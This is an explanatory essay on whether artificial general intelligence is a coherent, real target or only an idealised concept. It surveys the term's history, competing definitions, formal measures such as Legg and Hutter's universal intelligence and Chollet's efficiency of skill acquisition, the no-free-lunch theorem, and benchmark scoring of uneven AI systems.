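# Is artificial general intelligence a real target or an idealised concept?

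## What is AGI, and what exactly is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on how wide that range is, how well the system has to perform, and whether being able to learn a task is enough. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is designed for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. People disagree about whether any AGI exists yet. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model Astra.

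Public discussion usually treats AGI as a point that AI development will reach on some date. People who hold the idealisation view think this is a mistake, because AGI is an idealised concept that no real system need match and a poor description of how AI is likely to develop. People who hold the natural-target view think that a general-purpose system (one model or agent that can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each) is a real and identifiable kind of thing that AI development tends towards.

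Most of the systems now under discussion are language models, programs that take in text and predict the next word. Developers make one by running a huge quantity of writing through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and correcting the numbers slightly after each poor prediction. Predicting the next word of a physics solution requires something like knowledge of physics, so, as Musser explains, the training gives the program a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. Further training turns the program into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

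An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions. It might search the web, run some code, read the result and then choose its next step. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. But Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that a machine that scores well on a human examination may still lack abilities that a person with the same score would have.

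### Where the term came from

AI researchers pursued general intelligence before the term AGI existed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the subject (Wang, 2007), recounts that early projects with this aim failed and that most of the field moved to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s.

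Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, made the first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on the future of war. Gubrud meant AI systems "that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take a person's place in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. They would not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Gubrud adds that real AI systems will probably be only roughly humanlike, and will evolve through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence", a reservation that would suit a defender of the idealisation view.

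Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and a second group later arrived at it independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) records that Goertzel dropped that title because narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The phrase "strong AI" already existed, but Goertzel objects in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that it implied a program like IBM's chess champion Deep Blue was weak, and that the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The new name also recalled psychology's "g factor", or general factor, a single statistical quantity extracted from many test scores that accounts for much of their tendency to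 rise and fall together.

The term "AGI" was polemical. Mitchell describes it as a reaction by researchers who felt that colleagues absorbed in projects like Deep Blue had lost sight of the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as a pejorative because it sorted researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, though some of the narrow projects later proved useful to everyone. In their book *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) presented the term as a name for a body of work that had lacked one. A small field grew up around it, with a workshop of about 40 people in 2006, annual conferences from 2008 and a journal from 2009.

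The proceedings of that first workshop already contain replies to the objections that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that special-purpose systems do better than general ones. Both objections are still central to the dispute. The founders also did not take "general" literally. Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, and claims only that some systems can be more general than others.

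### Three families of definition

As the term spread, its definitions multiplied. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, sorts the prominent ones into three clusters.

Some define AGI by the ability to learn new tasks. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel (2007) give a more careful definition, in which an AGI need not be able to solve every kind of problem but has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". François Chollet later proposed a similar definition, based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

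Others define AGI as AI that matches human cognition. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, describes it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

The remaining family of definitions is based on economic work. The best known is in the charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI* (2025), a briefing from an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a stricter definition. It requires an AGI to be able to take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement that goes further in tying AGI to economics, under which OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI once its systems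 could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Goldfeder and colleagues place all these definitions on two axes. One separates systems that can *learn* to do tasks from systems that can already *do* them. The other is the range of tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Musser adds that performance is separate from generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The table compares some of the definitions on all three points.

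| Source of the definition | Learn or do | Range of tasks | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Both | Industrial and military work that needs human intelligence | Good enough to replace a person |
| Voss | Learn | Anything | None stated |
| Hassabis | Do | Nearly all human cognitive tasks | Roughly human |
| OpenAI | Do | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans |
| METR | Do | The vast majority of non-physical work | Expert |

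Whether AGI is defined by learning or by doing affects which systems qualify. A system that performs most office jobs well because its training covered them, but cannot learn an unfamiliar job, might satisfy OpenAI's definition but would fail Voss's. A system that starts out knowing almost nothing but can master any skill after a week of practice would satisfy Voss's definition, but would fail OpenAI's when first switched on. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, judges present systems by how they learn when he complains to Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet.

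The range of tasks expected of an AGI has also changed over time. Minsky's list included greasing a car. Mitchell recalls that as machines kept struggling to handle physical objects, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. On the broadest reading, an AGI can solve *all* problems. Wang notes that critics have used this reading to attack the field, although no AGI researcher has proposed it as a goal.

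### Idealised, vague and incoherent concepts

Calling AGI an idealisation compares it to the idealised models used in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes these as deliberate simplifications or distortions of something complicated that make it easier to handle. For example, a physicist calculating how far a puck will slide across an ice rink in one second may assume that the ice has no friction. All real ice has some friction, but so little that the answer is still nearly right, and the physicist can put the friction back into the equations when the difference matters.

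The encyclopedia reports a test from the philosopher Ronald Laymon for when a false description of this kind tells us about real things. As the properties of real systems get closer to the ideal, their behaviour must get closer to the ideal behaviour too. The frictionless calculation for ice passes, because it becomes more accurate as the rink gets smoother. Other cases fail because the system at the limit behaves differently from systems that fall short of it.

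The same test applies to AGI. Suppose that AI systems can do 99 of the 100 steps in developing a drug and a person has to do the last one. A hypothetical AGI that could do all 100 is a good guide to these systems if the work goes almost as fast as it would with full automation. But it will mislead us if the whole project is held up until the person finishes, even though almost every step is automated.

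An idealised concept is different from an incoherent one. Ladyman, in *Idealization*, contrasts two imaginary machines. The first is a Carnot engine, a perfectly reversible heat engine. Nobody can build one, but it is a respectable concept in physics. Its efficiency is 1 − T_c/T_h, where T_h is the absolute temperature of the heat source and T_c is that of the surroundings that receive its waste heat. With a source at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the efficiency is 50%, and an engineer can judge a real engine by how close it gets to that figure. The second is a perpetual-motion machine that turns heat entirely into work and has no other effect. The second law of thermodynamics rules it out, however much we idealise. Ladyman warns that the border between the two cases is less clean than it looks, because the laws of physics themselves involve idealisations. A strictly incoherent concept,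 such as the largest whole number, is worse than either because its description contradicts itself.

Vagueness is a different and much milder complaint. "Tall" is vague because no sharp line marks where tallness begins, but plenty of people are clearly tall. An operational definition, which states a test and a threshold, can remove the vagueness by stipulating that "tall" means over 190 centimetres, though the exact threshold is arbitrary.

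Critics of AGI do not always keep these charges apart. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" fails to define any coherent property, because humans differ widely and there is no canonical set of tasks, no agreed way to combine scores and no fixed budget of resources. These points seem right, but a phrase that leaves these details open is not contradictory, and someone who specifies the people, tasks, weights and budget has a definite property. The difficulty is that many different specifications are equally defensible. That makes "human-level" vague, or ambiguous between several meanings, but does not prove it incoherent.

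### Four questions

With these distinctions in hand, the dispute over AGI breaks up into four questions that people often run together.

1. Can anyone define AGI without contradiction?
2. Do the various definitions pick out the same systems?
3. Do the abilities that AGI bundles together belong together in fact?
4. Will AI development pass through a recognisable AGI stage?

Whether the concept of AGI contradicts itself is a question of logic and mathematics, so answering it doesn't require testing an AI system. It is also the easiest question for defenders of AGI to answer, since they need only one consistent definition.

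*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is near, or already here, to people using different definitions without saying so. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the two sides in the ensuing dispute largely agreed about what the model did. They disagreed about whether it counted as AGI, which further test results could not have settled. The differences between definitions would hardly matter if the first system to meet one also met all the others, or if its successor did so a few months later, but they would matter a great deal if meeting the others took decades more.

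Whether the abilities belong together is an empirical question that a definition can't settle. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities, which can even conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues the opposite for language models. Brain damage can take away a person's speech and leave their mathematics and chess intact, but he told Musser that language models have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities, so mastering language opens the way to an unlimited range of tasks.

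The remaining question is whether AGI would be a recognisable stage, meaning a period when observers could say that AI had reached AGI, and when saying so would tell them something they did not already know from the list of what the systems can do. Forecasters generally need such a stage to exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, has to choose among several possible targets and settles on human-level general capability. Some of the people most committed to AGI have doubts about such a stage. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel tells Musser, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

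The idealisation view accepts that some definition of AGI is coherent but answers no to the other questions. It holds that a system could meet one definition without meeting another, that the bundle of abilities reflects a peculiarity of humans, and that AI will pass the human level at different times in different tasks. Some critics also deny that AGI is coherent, as Goldfeder and colleagues do for many existing definitions. Strictly, this objection conflicts with the idealisation view, because a self-contradictory concept cannot serve even as an ideal.

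People who hold the natural-target view answer yes to all of these questions, though they accept some imprecision in the definitions of AGI. They see the definitions as rough pointers to one underlying thing, much as people could point to gold long before chemists could say what made it gold.

Mixed answers are possible, and some are attractive. Someone can think that the definitions of AGI conflict but that the abilities do belong together, just as doctors may disagree about the exact temperature at which a fever begins even though fever is a real condition. Someone else might expect the abilities to improve together, but so smoothly that no stage stands out. Or the abilities might have no deep connection, and a company might still put them all into one product because customers prefer to buy one. AI would then reach a recognisable AGI stage more because of commerce than because of the nature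 of intelligence.

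## Can general intelligence be defined without contradiction?

General intelligence can be defined without contradiction, and AI researchers have written several formal definitions that are mathematically consistent. However, every measure of generality so far requires first deciding which tasks count and how much, and most arguments that AGI is incoherent are objections to this requirement.

### Universal intelligence

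The most ambitious attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. They collected psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Always guessing "one" is best if the coins are fair, but a cleverer player will notice if they are biased and change the guess.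 Almost any game, exam or job fits this framework, because the rules for giving rewards define the goal.

An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent and μ is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance, provided that their rewards never add up to more than 1.
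- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, the expected answer to an intelligence test question about what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. We call 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.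 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Under the formula, a specialist can score lower than a mediocre generalist. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that performs perfectly in the most complex environment and earns nothing in the others scores 1/32, or about 0.03. A generalist that earns half the available reward in all three scores about 0.20. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that only remembers which actions have led to reward.

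Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because K is not computable. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that produces some output, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness therefore had to approximate the measure to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

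Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their definition, but they don't think a definition has to serve as a practical test. They compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and no finite set of checks can establish that. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes some fixed list of checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather define the concept cleanly and accept imperfect tests. This seems logically right to me, because a concept can be free of contradiction even if we can't measure it.

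The formula also defines a perfect agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, with the highest possible score. AIXI is not computable either, so it is an idealisation like the Carnot engine. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computable agents can get as close as we like to AIXI's score, for instance by storing a long enough table of its opening moves. No general procedure exists for filling in the table, so the proof does not give engineers a way to build such an agent.

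### The choice of reference machine

A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K is always relative to a particular universal computer, the reference machine. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. But even a ten-bit change in K multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

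Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort an agent's score. In one possible environment, the agent's first action determines all its rewards. Pressing the left button brings the maximum reward for ever, and pressing the right button brings nothing for ever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent that begins by pressing left scores above 0.999 and every agent that begins by pressing right scores below 0.001, whatever they would do in other environments.

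This rigged machine is only mildly unusual. It shrinks the weights of all the original environments to a thousandth of what they were, roughly the effect of making every program ten bits longer. With similar constructions, Leike and Hutter can push AIXI close to the bottom of the scale and put any computable agent, even one that does nothing, close to the top.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings can depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural ones. Requiring a machine to translate easily to and from some approved machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the approved machine.

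Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective", which may be a little strong. Once we fix the reference machine, each agent has a definite score, just as a car has a definite speed once we say what it is moving relative to. But their result does show that mathematics alone cannot decide which environments matter.

Universal intelligence also does not measure how human-like or useful a system is. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Workplaces such as an accountant's office are very complicated environments, which have tiny weights in the sum, so a system could do badly at every job in the economy and lose hardly any of its score.

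### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", rather than trying to cover every environment. The definition takes into account the system's built-in knowledge (its priors), how much practice it has had (its experience), and how far new situations differ from the ones it practised on. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

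Counting priors and practice matters because developers can use either to give a program skill. An engineer can write the answers into a program by hand, or train it on so many examples that hardly any situation is new. OpenAI's program Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

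Chollet can disagree completely with Legg and Hutter about whether a system is intelligent. One example is a gigantic table that lists a good response to every situation. Legg and Hutter say they would not care how such a machine worked, and would rate it very highly if it succeeded in many environments. For Chollet, a program that only records somebody else's solutions is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Both definitions are consistent, but they define different things. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, doubts that our sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is one sign of it.

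Chollet insists on a stated scope because he thinks human abilities are general only in a limited sense. He compares them to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and climb well too, and human bodies can do many things they did not evolve to do, but they cannot function on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they do worse than a very crude rule of thumb at finding the *longest* route.

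Chollet calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim at AGI in an absolute sense. But he thinks researchers could build a system that covers the human range of tasks and learns them as efficiently as people do, and he would call that system general AI.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Many critics think a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, rules out general intelligence. David Wolpert and William Macready published its best-known version in 1997. Applied to learning, it means that all learning rules do equally well on cases they have not seen, if we average over every possible problem and count each one equally.

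A small example with three points, A, B and C, shows why. A function assigns "yes" or "no" to each point, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. A learner sees the answers at A and B and has to guess the answer at C. The table compares two rules for guessing. The pattern rule repeats the answer if A and B agree, and otherwise guesses "yes". The contrarian rule always guesses the opposite of the pattern rule.

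| A | B | C (unseen) | Pattern rule | Contrarian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes, right | no, wrong |
| yes | yes | no | yes, wrong | no, right |
| yes | no | yes | yes, right | no, wrong |
| yes | no | no | yes, wrong | no, right |
| no | yes | yes | yes, right | no, wrong |
| no | yes | no | yes, wrong | no, right |
| no | no | yes | no, wrong | yes, right |
| no | no | no | no, right | yes, wrong |

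Each rule is right in four cases out of eight. No other rule can do better, because whatever the learner sees at A and B, exactly two functions still fit, and they have different values at C. Any prediction for C that is right for one function is therefore wrong for the other.

The important assumption is that all eight functions are equally likely. The answers at A and B then give no information about C, so nobody can learn to predict C from them. Suppose instead that the two constant functions (all "yes" and all "no") each come up 35% of the time, and the other six come up 5% of the time each. The pattern rule is then right 80% of the time and the contrarian rule 20%.

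The real world looks much more like the second case. Chollet points out that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the problems that arise in it are not a uniform sample of all conceivable problems. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they did not weight environments uniformly.

The theorem does show that a learner can only beat chance by making assumptions, and that there will always be some imaginary world in which those assumptions make it do worse than chance. So no learner can be good at everything. But the assumptions can be very broad, such as that simple patterns tend to continue. The theorem is compatible with one system that learns everything people have ever wanted to learn, and it doesn't show that a system must specialise in a field such as chess or protein folding.

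Critics often draw a stronger conclusion from the theorem than this. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun cites it as a reason why there can never be a completely general intelligence. But in the same conversation he says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He explains that he objects to the word "general". Someone who expects AGI in Hassabis's sense could agree with LeCun about all of this and just use a different word.

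### Are the existing definitions inconsistent?

LeCun's paper with Goldfeder and colleagues develops the objection into a case against nearly every existing definition. It starts by claiming that human intelligence is specialised. Walking is easy for people and chess is hard, while the reverse is true for computers, which suggests that people are good at the things they evolved to do. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with a cheap computer, and we think he is good only because we compare him to other people. Humans also cannot do some things at all that other animals do well, such as echolocation.

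Goldfeder and colleagues set three criteria for a useful definition of AGI. The goal must be feasible, the definition must be internally consistent, and someone must be able to assess progress towards the goal. They find that every definition they examine fails at least one.

One objection to Legg and Hutter's definition is that it is infeasible, because an agent with finite energy cannot be strong in all computable environments. If it divides its energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This argument has two problems. First, learning one thing often helps with many others, as arithmetic does, so tasks do not simply compete for a fixed budget. Second, universal intelligence is a scale, and an agent can get a respectable score without being strong everywhere, even if it cannot reach the maximum. The weights given to environments fall so fast that nearly all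 of the score comes from a finite number of them.

The charge of inconsistency applies to most of the human-centred definitions, including Hassabis's. Critics who make this charge argue that humans are not general, so a definition based on human abilities cannot define *general* intelligence. They also call Chollet's description of human thinking as general in a limited sense a contradiction in terms.

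I don't think using "general" in a limited sense is a contradiction. A general hospital treats a wide range of illnesses, and the term is coherent even though the hospital provides only medical care. If a label suggests more than its definition covers, that is a reason to change the label, but the definition can still be consistent. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that their argument is mere semantics. They reply that semantics matter when a field is choosing its goal, and that treating humans as the model of generality could make researchers aim too low. They may well be right, but their reply is about which goal to choose and doesn't show that the definition is contradictory.

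Their strongest criterion is assessability. They criticise OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, as inconsistent because it covers only a subset of tasks, and as unassessable because an evaluator would need an ever-growing set of tests.

In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) offers what he considers the best version of the economic definition, under which AGI would do about 90% of economically important non-physical tasks as well and as cheaply as an average professional. But technology changes which tasks are economically important. Monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and typesetting and spellchecking used to be jobs. If AGI means automating most of the valuable work of the day, Togelius says, we have already reached it several times.

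We could fix the list of tasks as of January 2025, but then AGI would mean something else next year. Or we could include every task that will ever become valuable, but then we'd have to wait decades to find out whether a system qualified. Togelius finds both options unacceptable, but the fixed list seems much less bad to me than he suggests. Economists periodically revise the basket of goods they use to measure inflation, which makes long-term comparisons awkward but doesn't make inflation meaningless.

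Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This does avoid testing a system on everything it might already know. But an evaluator would still have to choose which tasks to time it on, and they leave "useful" undefined. It is also a remarkably demanding goal for people who reject generality. A system that could learn to beat humans at any human task would count as an AGI under most definitions that are based on learning. (Their separate case that specialised systems will outperform general ones is about how AI will develop, and would not make AGI incoherent even if it is correct.)

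### General or universal?

The dispute became public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Hassabis agreed with LeCun that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He was appealing to the idea of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation if it has unlimited time and memory. He said that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines.

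Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't see the problems we are missing.

Neither standard helps much in deciding which systems are general. Hassabis's is too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also be a universal computer, and nobody thinks such a machine was generally intelligent. It could run any program, but someone else would have to find the right one. Hassabis does speak of learning, which is more demanding, but a system with unlimited time can "learn" by trying every possible program in turn.

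Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is too hard to meet. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 100 yes-or-no features has to cover 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to store the answer for every case, which no computer on Earth could do. By this standard, a person, a spam filter and any AI that anyone will ever build all cover practically none of the possible problems. But nobody wants most of those problems solved. We want to know how much a system can do of the small, structured part that matters to us, and a person can do far more of it than a spam filter can.

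LeCun and Hassabis judge human ability by different standards, as their remarks on chess show. LeCun says people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. LeCun is comparing human performance to what is computationally possible, while Hassabis is looking at the range of things people have learned to do. Hassabis also credits individual brains with the work of whole societies, since no single person could design and build a 747. Chollet accepts that people become more general when they pool their efforts over time and use tools, but thinks they still fall far short of universality.

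### The theorems in *The Relativity of AGI*

*The Relativity of AGI*, the most technical attack on AGI, defines it relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. Given these, an agent must meet nine conditions. It must do well on most tasks, adapt to new ones, benefit from earlier experience, combine its skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals on its own, use tools well, judge accurately how likely it is to succeed, and obey constraints.

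This is a definition of AGI, and it appears to be consistent, since some of the paper's own proofs assume that agents satisfying it exist. The paper argues against the idea that a system could be an AGI in an absolute sense, without anyone specifying the tasks. Its several theorems against that idea are weaker than they sound.

One theorem shows that the same agent can count as AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof compares a world that contains only a task the agent does well with a world that contains only a task it does badly. But nobody would propose a single task as a test of generality, and the theorem doesn't show whether two sensible mixes would ever give different results.

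A tiny change in the mix of tasks can end an agent's claim to AGI only if the agent was already on the borderline, as with any pass mark. Another result is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes can do this to an agent, but the proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose an AGI may fail at up to 5% of tasks and an agent fails at 1%. If we add tasks that it always fails, it keeps its status until they make up about 4% of the mix.

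A theorem on robustness contains a plain mistake. It is meant to show that an agent breaks the robustness condition if some kind of change to the tasks ever makes it do noticeably worse. But the condition allows a proportion of such failures, so if the limit is 5%, an agent that does noticeably worse on 1% of tasks still satisfies it. The proof works only if the limit is zero.

*The Relativity of AGI* claims that no computer program can reliably certify whether a system is an AGI, and that an AI therefore can't certify itself or its successors. This claim relies on Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide correctly from the code of every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The difficulty comes from programs that may run for ever, but the paper applies the theorem to agents with a fixed budget,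 which have to stop. If there are finitely many tasks, an evaluator can run the agent on each one until its budget runs out and check the results. If there are too many tasks for that, the evaluator can estimate the success rate from a random sample.

Even where Rice's theorem does apply, it rules out only a method that works for *every* program. No method can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, but anyone can see that a program which prints one word and exits will stop.

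*The Relativity of AGI* also calls AGI timelines a category error, because a forecast that doesn't specify the tasks and the evaluation method has no formal meaning. By the same reasoning, a forecast that specifies both is meaningful. The paper's sound results all point to the need to specify these details, and none shows that it can't be done.

### Generality relative to tasks and resources

Comparing systems directly doesn't remove the need to choose tasks. Suppose one system counts as more general than another if it does at least as well at everything and better at something. This definition needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent ever beats another in this way across all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment rewards what the first did and punishes what the second did, and another does the reverse. Even a brilliant agent therefore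 cannot outrank a foolish one. The comparison becomes useful only once we leave out the perverse environments, and deciding which to leave out is a way of choosing tasks.

Resources are more controversial. Legg and Hutter think they have no place in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they point out, we would not call it *more* intelligent because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but a claim about what a system can do needs some limit on time and other resources. Without one, a program that tries every possible answer can solve any puzzle whose solution it can check.

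Only a relative notion of generality survives all these objections. A system is general over a stated range of tasks, to a stated level, within a stated budget. For example, we could define an AGI as a system that can do 90% of the non-physical tasks that people in the United States were paid to do in 2025, at least as well as the typical person who did them and at no greater cost. We would weight each task by the hours people spent on it and allow the system a week to learn each one. This definition is not contradictory, and an evaluator could test whether a system meets it by drawing tasks at random.

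Someone else could reasonably choose another country, weight tasks by wages instead of hours, or require 99%. Two people who made different choices could disagree about whether the same system was an AGI, and both could be right by their own definitions. This would happen more often if the system's abilities were uneven. A system that was equally good at everything would get the same result whichever tasks were chosen, but one that was excellent at programming and very bad at planning a project could pass or fail depending on how much each counted.

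## Is there one human-level line for an uneven system to cross?

A system with uneven abilities does not reach human level at any one moment. It may overtake people at algebra years before it can read a clock face as well as they do. Judging it overall requires choosing a rule for combining its strengths and weaknesses, and the same system can count as human-level under one sensible rule and fall far short under another.

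Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A jagged system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from a person's. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

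### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) try to replace arguments about AGI with a percentage score. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both range of abilities and level of skill.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. The team chose ten broad abilities, broke each one into tasks like those in tests for people, and gave each ability 10% of the total score. They count an AI that scores 100% as an AGI.

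| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

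Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain new information, such as the name of a person you met yesterday. Both models scored zero on it. Their training had ended before anyone used them, so they could not keep learning from their conversations.

Users can get around this by pasting everything relevant into the conversation, since GPT-5 can take in very long texts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as memory. They point out that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on projects that last for weeks.

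Other researchers would score the same system differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. A model that reliably wrote notes to a file and looked them up the next day could then earn credit for memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

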